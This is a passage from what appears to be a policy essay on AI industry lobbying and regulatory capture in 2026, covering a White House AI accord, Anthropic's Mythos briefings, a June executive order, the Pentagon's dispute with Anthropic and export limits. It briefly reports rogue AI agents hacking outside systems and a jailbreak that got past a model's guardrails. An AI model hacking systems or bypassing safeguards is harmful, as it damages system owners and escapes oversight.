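The charge that companies seek weak rules has more completed examples. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the size at which a model counts as advanced. One congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for such models, written with industry's participation, grew weaker with each draft until its human rights protections were optional. Sacks's account includes none of this and concentrates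 on the companies that ask for rules.

People who allege regulatory capture can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations from companies and investors that would benefit from being believed, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks also comes from venture capital, where light rules help the startups that investors own. Anyone worried about weak rules could ask in turn why a technology investor was running AI policy. On the other side, researchers who study corporate power depend on foundations that worry about it, and safety advocates get money from donors who also hold shares in Anthropic. Shared funding shows that people agree with each other, but not who is right about the rules.

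Even if everyone is sincere, any outcome will look like capture to somebody unless the accuser says beforehand what a good outcome would be. Sacks would call it capture by Anthropic if Congress required audits, while Birhane and colleagues would see capture by the whole industry if Congress did nothing. This is why Carpenter and Moss put defining a good outcome first.

### The White House accord

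The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, is a good test case for the definition because the companies it covers helped write it.

Trump's AI industry pledge shows the influence of company executives. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft to the other executives, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win them over. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, reported that Politico's sources confirmed the story, though two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

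In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking into systems they should not enter. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

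The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the text doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Deadlines came later, on December 3, when the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

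Compared with no policy at all, this is probably not against the public interest. Outside audits are worth having, and the administration had been skeptical of them. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" and that officials distrusted the politics of the groups best placed to do them. But the gain may be small. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to.

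The accord looks much worse than a law, under which a regulator could choose the auditor, publish the results and stop a release. Under the accord, a company can ignore its auditor and lose only some goodwill. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had named a retreat to industry self-regulation as one form that capture could take.

Whether the accord was regulatory capture depends on what would have happened without it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Two weeks earlier Trump had called fears about AI a hoax, and Vice President JD Vance had warned that calls for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" for companies that would profit from it. If those remarks reflected the administration's position, it would probably have done nothing without the accord, and the companies gave Trump a somewhat stronger policy than he would otherwise have had.

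But pressure for stricter regulation was building. Rogue AI agents had hacked into outside systems, an election was weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Eastland cites. Zuckerberg had also used an August phone call with Trump to oppose the FINRA-style regulator, according to Politico reporting cited in 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. Companies can cite a voluntary pact as a reason not to create a regulator. Johnson's part also matters because the Speaker largely decides which bills reach a vote in the House.

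The accord places no burden on companies that did not sign, so it does not support the strict-rules charge for now, though it could later. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to do the same. If Congress enacts the accord as written, the signers will have drafted their own regulation and, through their regular meetings, the standards that go with it.

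### What would show capture

The accord comes closer to meeting the definition than anything else in this section, but it still falls short. There is strong evidence, mostly from anonymous sources, that an industry shaped the text, but none that it changed the government's course.

The most useful find would be a plan that officials dropped after Zuckerberg's draft arrived, such as a binding order they had written or a bill that House leaders had been ready to move. That would be strong evidence that his draft caused the change. Successive drafts would also help, because they would show whether officials asked for penalties or government-chosen auditors and then dropped those demands. Lobbying reports will not contain any of this information.

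The other gap is the lack of a measure of the public interest that both sides accept before they see the result. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, but only preventing harm had near-universal support, coming up in 15 of the 17 interviews. That goal can at least be checked, because the auditors' findings, if the companies publish them, will show whether the controls catch dangerous behavior and whether anyone acts on it. Microsoft and Amazon are a rough comparison, since their leaders attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. If the signers' controls are no better than theirs after a year, the accord will have done little for safety, and it will matter a great deal whether it also kept a law from passing.

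## The view that warnings about danger justify special access

Some people think an AI developer has a duty to warn officials when its products are dangerous, though critics who allege capture distrust companies that do so. The developer learns what a new model can do months before anyone else, and officials who hear late have less time to act. *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), a Bloomberg Government editorial, took this view and called Anthropic's process "public-spirited" after the company held back a model skilled at hacking and briefed the government about it.

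### The duty to warn

AI companies make this argument themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026), Amodei writes that AI models went in four years from barely managing a line of coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He says people who judged AI by what it could do in 2023 saw something like a new consumer app, and those who expected far more could rarely persuade officials. He concludes that people who can see what is coming have to say so. He calls being open about the risks "my duty as an AI leader" and regards the resulting public worry as democratic accountability, not a marketing failure.

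OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted. The paper argues that no single company should set the pace of AI development, but that officials know too little about how far AI is already speeding up its own development to set that pace well. Government also has resources that companies lack, such as classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defense. On this reasoning, a company that keeps a worrying test result to itself may not understand how bad the result is.

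In 2026, AI companies could have stayed silent about the risks of their models. Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in his first week back in office. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the government lost tools designed to reveal such risks as a result, so it depended more on what companies chose to disclose.

On this view, cautious companies also need access because officials will hear from AI companies in any case, and if the cautious ones stay away, officials will hear only from those who think the danger is exaggerated. But people outside the companies worry too. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with Trump's movement urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. They could not,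 however, supply facts about a model that only its developer had used.

The duty to warn justifies telling officials quickly what a model can do, and doing so in private if publicity would help attackers. It does not entitle the company to a private say in the rule that follows, because its rivals and critics have as good a claim to be heard on that rule. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had both kinds of contact with officials within weeks.

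### From Mythos Preview to the June order

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan a general release. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations got the model to repair their own systems first. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. The company committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay.

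Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed Anthropic official, that the company briefed senior officials before any external release, including people at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Some partners had already used the model for several weeks by April 7, so if the official was counting partners as external, the briefings took place in March or earlier. A co-founder then confirmed on the record that Anthropic had told the administration about the model, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). The briefings are therefore well established, though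 mostly on the company's word. Nobody has published what Anthropic said in them.

A briefing also doesn't let officials check a company's claims for themselves. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access to the model, while the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Without access, CISA had to rely on the company's account of the model.

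Officials wanted these conversations too. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Yet on April 17 Amodei was at the White House, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had also called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model.

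At the end of April, the contact moved from warnings to the drafting of an executive order. The White House cyber office, led by Sean Cairncross, began discussing the order with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which commented on the wording and identified their red lines. The office's lawyer asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the draft did not go through the usual review by other agencies. All of this comes from one unnamed source cited by TechCentral.ie, and the three companies declined to comment.

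The draft executive order asked developers to give the government access to powerful models 90 days before release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies called this too burdensome, and The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* cites reports that they wanted 14 days. On May 21, the White House canceled the signing about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called, but Musk said he spoke to Trump only afterward, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

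White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order. WIRED's sources say executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a policy forever. Trump signed a 30-day version on June 2, without a ceremony, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. The episode supports the claim that companies that stay out of policy discussions leave them to others, since one phone call from a skeptic stopped the order and continued pressure brought it back. But the companies pressing for a policy, which the reports do not name, may be the same ones that wanted it shorter.

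Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA director uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. The 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, which is an earlier stage than the public release described in news reports. The tests cover only hacking ability and leave out biological weapons and loss of control, which Amodei expects to be the next dangers.

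Mythos probably led to the order, though this is an inference. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes someone from the national security world as saying that "No one cared about AI until Mythos." But a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that work on a framework for testing models before government use began before Mythos came out. CAISI had already signed testing agreements with frontier developers. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, so officials would have faced the problem even without Anthropic.

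It is unclear whether the private briefings led to the order. Anthropic also announced the model publicly, and the announcement alone might have alarmed the Treasury. The briefings probably helped officials judge how seriously to take the announcement, but no available evidence separates the effects of the two.

### The hostile reading

Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, interprets the same events as a sales campaign. Anthropic told the government that models like its own were dangerous, and it let only a few chosen partners use the one it had held back. It then got an order under which developers restrict their models in the same way. Alberto does not doubt the company's honesty, but argues that withholding a model and publicizing it are separate choices, and that Anthropic gained both credit for restraint and a great deal of advertising by doing both. Developers who decline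 to take part will look as if they have something to hide, and large customers may avoid them. The timing was also convenient because Anthropic was preparing to go public.

Private warnings about AI danger do resemble confidential reports of unpatched flaws, but who saw the details is still a problem. In August the White House showed companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic its draft framework for vetting models but had no plans to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported. Secrecy about unpatched flaws protects the public, but it is much harder to see how secrecy about the rules of a voluntary program does. Developers who weren't shown the draft cannot easily prepare for a standard they have not read.

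Other events don't fit well with Alberto's account of who got what, though. According to Jones Walker, a law firm, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on April 30. Ten days after the order, it restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models. Alberto compares the quarrels to professional wrestling, where the fights are staged. But if friendly meetings and lawsuits both count as evidence of a secret understanding, no evidence could count against it.

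The order also does little to keep out competitors. Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, was satisfied with the final version because its 30-day period lets companies comply "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had nearly the opposite fear from Alberto's. He warned in O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that the NSA's wide discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

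Some skeptics also suspect that Anthropic oversold the danger. The security entrepreneur Stanislav Fort showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs Anthropic had showcased, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). This weakens the claim that only Mythos could have found that bug, but it is weaker evidence against the overall danger, since spotting an already announced flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by the count in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

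### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle described the general pattern in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. When some American states and counties banned liquor sales on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors could not sell that day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to reward politicians who did. Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of support lasted.

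The commercial interest tends to show in the details of the rule. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how US air pollution law came to require new coal power plants to clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern producers of high-sulfur coal wanted a rule that took away the advantage of cleaner western coal, and the producers got one. A simple cap on emissions would have served the environmentalists at least as well and the eastern producers much worse.

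The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Anthropic is hard to place in this scheme because it holds the moral view and would also profit from some versions of the rule. Even if its motives are entirely sincere, its staff may find it easier to believe in rules that suit the company.

Technical claims about AI safety can also steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms, as Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) show, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). These firms benefit from not having a strict law, whereas Yandle's bootleggers want one. The June order fits Yew and Judge's account better than Yandle's, because companies warned of a national security danger and the result was a voluntary program that they helped design and that expressly rules out licensing.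 It is hard to blame the companies' safety claims for this, though, because the White House itself disliked regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for mandatory rules within days.

### Whether the rule costs the company anything

Defenders of the warnings can reply that a rule may be good even if some of its supporters have selfish motives. If Sunday drinking did great harm, the ban was a good law no matter how much bootleggers earned from it.

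Motive still matters when officials have to rely on testimony they cannot check, but Anthropic made it possible to check some of its claims later. For many flaws that were not yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Once the description is released, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. Until then, the hash reveals nothing to attackers. An official who doubts a company's motives can ask for this kind of evidence instead of guessing whether the company is sincere.

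Another reply is to ask whether a company backs rules that would burden it. In June 2026 both companies made proposals that go further than the order. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside Amodei's essay.

| | June 2 order | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Voluntary, by government | Required before release, by CAISI | Required regularly, by an independent evaluator |
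| Government can stop a release | No | No | Under some of the options offered |
| State laws on the same risks | Not addressed | Overridden | Kept, unless federal law is at least as strong |
| Protection from lawsuits | None | No blanket protection | None |

The main burdens on OpenAI would be time and disclosure. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. In return, OpenAI would get one national law in place of several state ones.

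Anthropic's framework would cost developers more. It includes fines that grow with worldwide revenue, requires evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, and gives companies that comply no immunity from lawsuits. Withholding immunity addresses one of the stronger objections to audit rules, that they would shield large companies from liability. The framework would cover Anthropic but almost no startups, because a developer of very large models falls under it only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

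The framework is less strict than the essay, however. Amodei compares AI to aircraft, which regulators must certify before they carry passengers, and writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. The framework has no such approval step. Evaluators review a developer's models regularly, but a new model could go on sale before they examined it. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer's next model or, in extreme cases, restrict the one already on sale. The framework lists these powers only as possible approaches and suggests that officials might begin with lighter measures.

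Backing a rule is weaker evidence that a company's warnings are sincere if the company already does what the rule requires, as Anthropic does with safety reports. A harder test is whether a company supports the provisions that would hurt it most, in a bill that might pass. Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but its own 2026 proposals would have to get through a Congress that passes few laws, so supporting them has done the company little harm so far.

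The closest earlier case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Amodei wrote two public letters about it and admits to "mixed feelings". He says nobody then knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. That worry was reasonable in 2024, but Anthropic would find it much harder to use against a similar bill now, because Amodei writes in his essay that "the risks are clearly here".

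## The view that government holds more power over the companies

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos while suing the Pentagon, and in June export controls took its two newest models offline. Some people conclude from events like these that the companies are the weaker side and that their executives seek access mainly because officials can hurt them.

### Rent extraction

The law professor Fred McChesney (2002) gives a theory for this view in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*. Economists use the word rent for income that a business gets through politics, such as the extra income from a legal cartel's higher prices. Stigler's industries are rent seekers because they ask officials for protection from competitors. McChesney argues that many payments to politicians instead come from what he calls rent extraction, in which officials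 threaten income that a business already earns in the market and the business pays them to stop.

McChesney's example is a one-dollar tax on a six-pack of beer. If the tax would cost brewers $300 million a year in lost profit, they would pay up to that much to prevent it. If Congress passes the tax, the money goes to the Treasury, but if the brewers pay to stop it, the money goes to legislators' campaigns. Legislators may therefore gain more from threatening the tax than from passing it. Politicians call bills introduced for this purpose "juice bills" or "milker bills". A product liability bill that was reintroduced in Congress year after year drew money from trial lawyers on one side and manufacturers on the other.

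The exchange need not involve money. McChesney mentions endorsements, keeping a plant open in a politician's district, and staying silent about a bill the company would normally oppose.

This view reverses the usual picture of lobbying. Olson argues that a few companies with a lot at stake can easily outmaneuver a scattered public. McChesney adds that a small, organized group is also easy to collect money from. A politician could threaten every American with a one-dollar tax, but nobody could gather 25 cents from each of them to pay the politician to drop it. By this reasoning, six AI companies whose chief executives can all meet at the White House are convenient targets.

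McChesney compares rent seeking to a contract, which benefits both parties, and rent extraction to handing a wallet to an armed robber. But a donation looks the same in both cases. According to the Independent Institute's review of his 1997 book on rent extraction, he meant the theory to supplement the usual account, not replace it.

The theory also depends on a judgment about which threats are bad. McChesney treats drug makers that pay to stop price controls as victims because he thinks the controls would do harm. Someone who thinks the controls would help patients could call the same payments corrosive capture. An AI company that spends money to defeat a safety law can always say it only wants to be left alone, but whether it is a victim depends on whether the law would have been good.

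### What the government can do to an AI company

McChesney mostly discusses legislators and their bills, but the threats to AI companies come mainly from the executive branch, which can often act by sending a letter, without a vote.

The Pentagon sets the terms of its purchases. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon can also label a supplier a supply chain risk, which bars the supplier from sensitive systems, and it has applied that label to Anthropic. The Commerce Department can restrict who uses a model by treating access as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the department's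 June directive to Anthropic an escalation in the use of such controls. The White House has asked OpenAI to hold back a release, and the Federal Trade Commission has sent subpoenas to both companies.

The government could also gain power over AI developers by taking shares in them. This is still only a possibility, but there is a close precedent. In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, about two weeks after Trump called on its chief executive to resign.

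### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. For a long time these limits caused no trouble. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed the agreement worth up to $200 million.

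That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. From December he and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, traded contract drafts by email. Their emails were respectful, but both sides were also making their case in public.

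On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

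Amodei said publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth followed with the supply chain designation and went much further by barring any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to stop using Claude. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

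The negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on March 9, in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and the Fifth Amendment by denying the company notice and a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that any one of these grounds would have been enough.

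The government based its technical case on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. That left the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic, which Michael had tied largely to the company's behavior in the press. Lin pointed out that while the government was calling Anthropic a potential saboteur, officials were discussing with the company how to use Mythos.

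In the other case, however, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the second designation in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He reasoned that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

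On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into "one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but other agencies can still use it.

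The Pentagon has a fair argument about the contract itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

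If the Pentagon had just ended the contract, Anthropic would have lost a customer. The order to defense contractors threatened sales that had nothing to do with the military, and Anthropic could avoid it only by giving up a contract term, which looks like extraction. In McChesney's account, though, politicians would rather be paid than carry out a threat, and Hegseth and Trump carried theirs out while a deal was still in reach. Lin attributed this to a wish to make a public example of the company, which makes sense if other suppliers were watching.

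### The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with guardrails that made it suitable for the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

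The government acted because a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails that unlocked Mythos-level abilities. The partner was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

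Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and other executives then negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the department lifted the restrictions on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The shutdown came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially on June 1 to sell shares to the public.

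This case looks more like regulation than the Pentagon dispute does. The department gave a specific reason and lifted the restriction once the company had dealt with that concern. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A private letter falls well short of such a process.

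In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of customers that the administration had approved. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who got access to frontier models. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak program needed government approval. The White House said that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true. The June 2 order makes the program voluntary, but a company that has just lost 18 days of sales on its best models may not feel free to refuse.

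### What other companies learned

People who hold this view argue that the rest of the industry learned from what happened to Anthropic to stay on good terms with the administration. Associations of government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and for not supporting Trump.

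The timing does not always fit this argument. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, before he had punished anybody, that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those suppliers may already have feared trouble, or may not have objected to the terms. OpenAI's restraint over GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the argument because it came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Ghaffary and Eastland connect the two.

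Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This may have been a way for people in the industry to object without their companies quarreling with the president by name.

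### Donations and influence

Technology companies and their executives have given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, together gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders have given MAGA Inc. $12 million since Trump's second inauguration.

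These donations fit capture and extraction about equally well. The donors got a president who prefers light regulation, appointed industry insiders and pressed Congress to curtail state AI laws. They may also have wanted to avoid the treatment Anthropic got, though the Brockmans gave before the break with the Pentagon and so cannot have been responding to it. If the donors paid for protection, it was incomplete, because OpenAI still had to hold back GPT-5.6. The government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic a directive, but that difference may have had nothing to do with money, because OpenAI had not yet released its model and nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak in it.

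Companies that fear the government can still shape its rules. Anthropic commented on the draft of the June 2 order in late April, two months after Trump had promised never to do business with it again. The industry also got a shorter testing period in that order, and Zuckerberg's draft led to the September accord. Officials can punish a company, but they also depend on it for information. The government therefore seems to have more power over who may sell what to whom, while the companies have more influence over the details of the rules.

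The access companies seek for protection also leads to favoritism. The June restriction ended after private talks between a company founder and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and a small developer that could not reach him might have waited much longer. Officials who approve the partner lists also decide whose systems get repaired first, and they could favor their donors. Steve Bannon sees "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and government staff, and Amy Kremer, another Trump supporter, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House".

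McChesney is less concerned about such payments, since he thinks the public is better off when a company buys off a destructive threat than when officials carry it out. He concedes that an organized group with money to spend invites more threats. With AI, safety may also suffer, because companies that have seen two models taken off the market because of one reported jailbreak have less reason to report the next.

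### Telling extraction from capture

The clearest difference between capture and extraction is that capture leaves a company better off than if the government had done nothing, while extraction leaves it worse off. By July Anthropic was selling the same models as on June 11, but it had lost 18 days of business and taken on new commitments, so that episode was not capture by Anthropic.

The company's concessions also help distinguish regulation from extraction. If it repaired the flaw that officials had complained about, it was complying with regulation, even if the procedure was poor. A donation, an endorsement or a dropped lawsuit would point to extraction. Anthropic did not drop its lawsuits in June, which counts against the idea that officials used the models to end the Pentagon dispute. The full text of Lutnick's letters would show whether they contained any other conditions.

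CAISI could also check Anthropic's claim that other models had similar weaknesses by trying comparable jailbreaks on every public model available in June. If several rival models failed in the same way, with equally dangerous results, the Commerce Department would have to explain why it restricted only Anthropic.

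## Whether access changes what governments do

To show that a policy is captured, a critic has to show that the industry changed what officials did. Defenders of lobbying reply that this rarely happens. Economists and political scientists have studied the question in other industries for decades. Their results look contradictory, but less so if one considers three questions separately. Researchers have good evidence that money gets meetings, mixed evidence that meetings change decisions, and very little evidence on whether the resulting decisions are worse for the public.

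### Whether money gets a meeting

Donors mostly give to politicians who agree with them, and politicians like meeting people who agree with them. Donors would therefore get more meetings than other people even if congressional offices never checked who had donated. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used a randomized experiment to separate the effect of donations from the effect of shared views.

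In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not cosponsored a bill to ban a chemical. To build support for the bill, it asked each office for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members. All of these visitors had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO called them "local campaign donors" in its emails to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It called them "local constituents" in the rest. The emails were otherwise identical, and CREDO's staff answered follow-up questions from a script.

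The donors met more senior people but did not get more meetings. About half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting (52% for donors and 57% for constituents). The member of Congress or the chief of staff took the meeting in 8 of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%) and in 3 of the 127 that did not (2.4%). Chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, but with so few offices the exact ratio is very uncertain.

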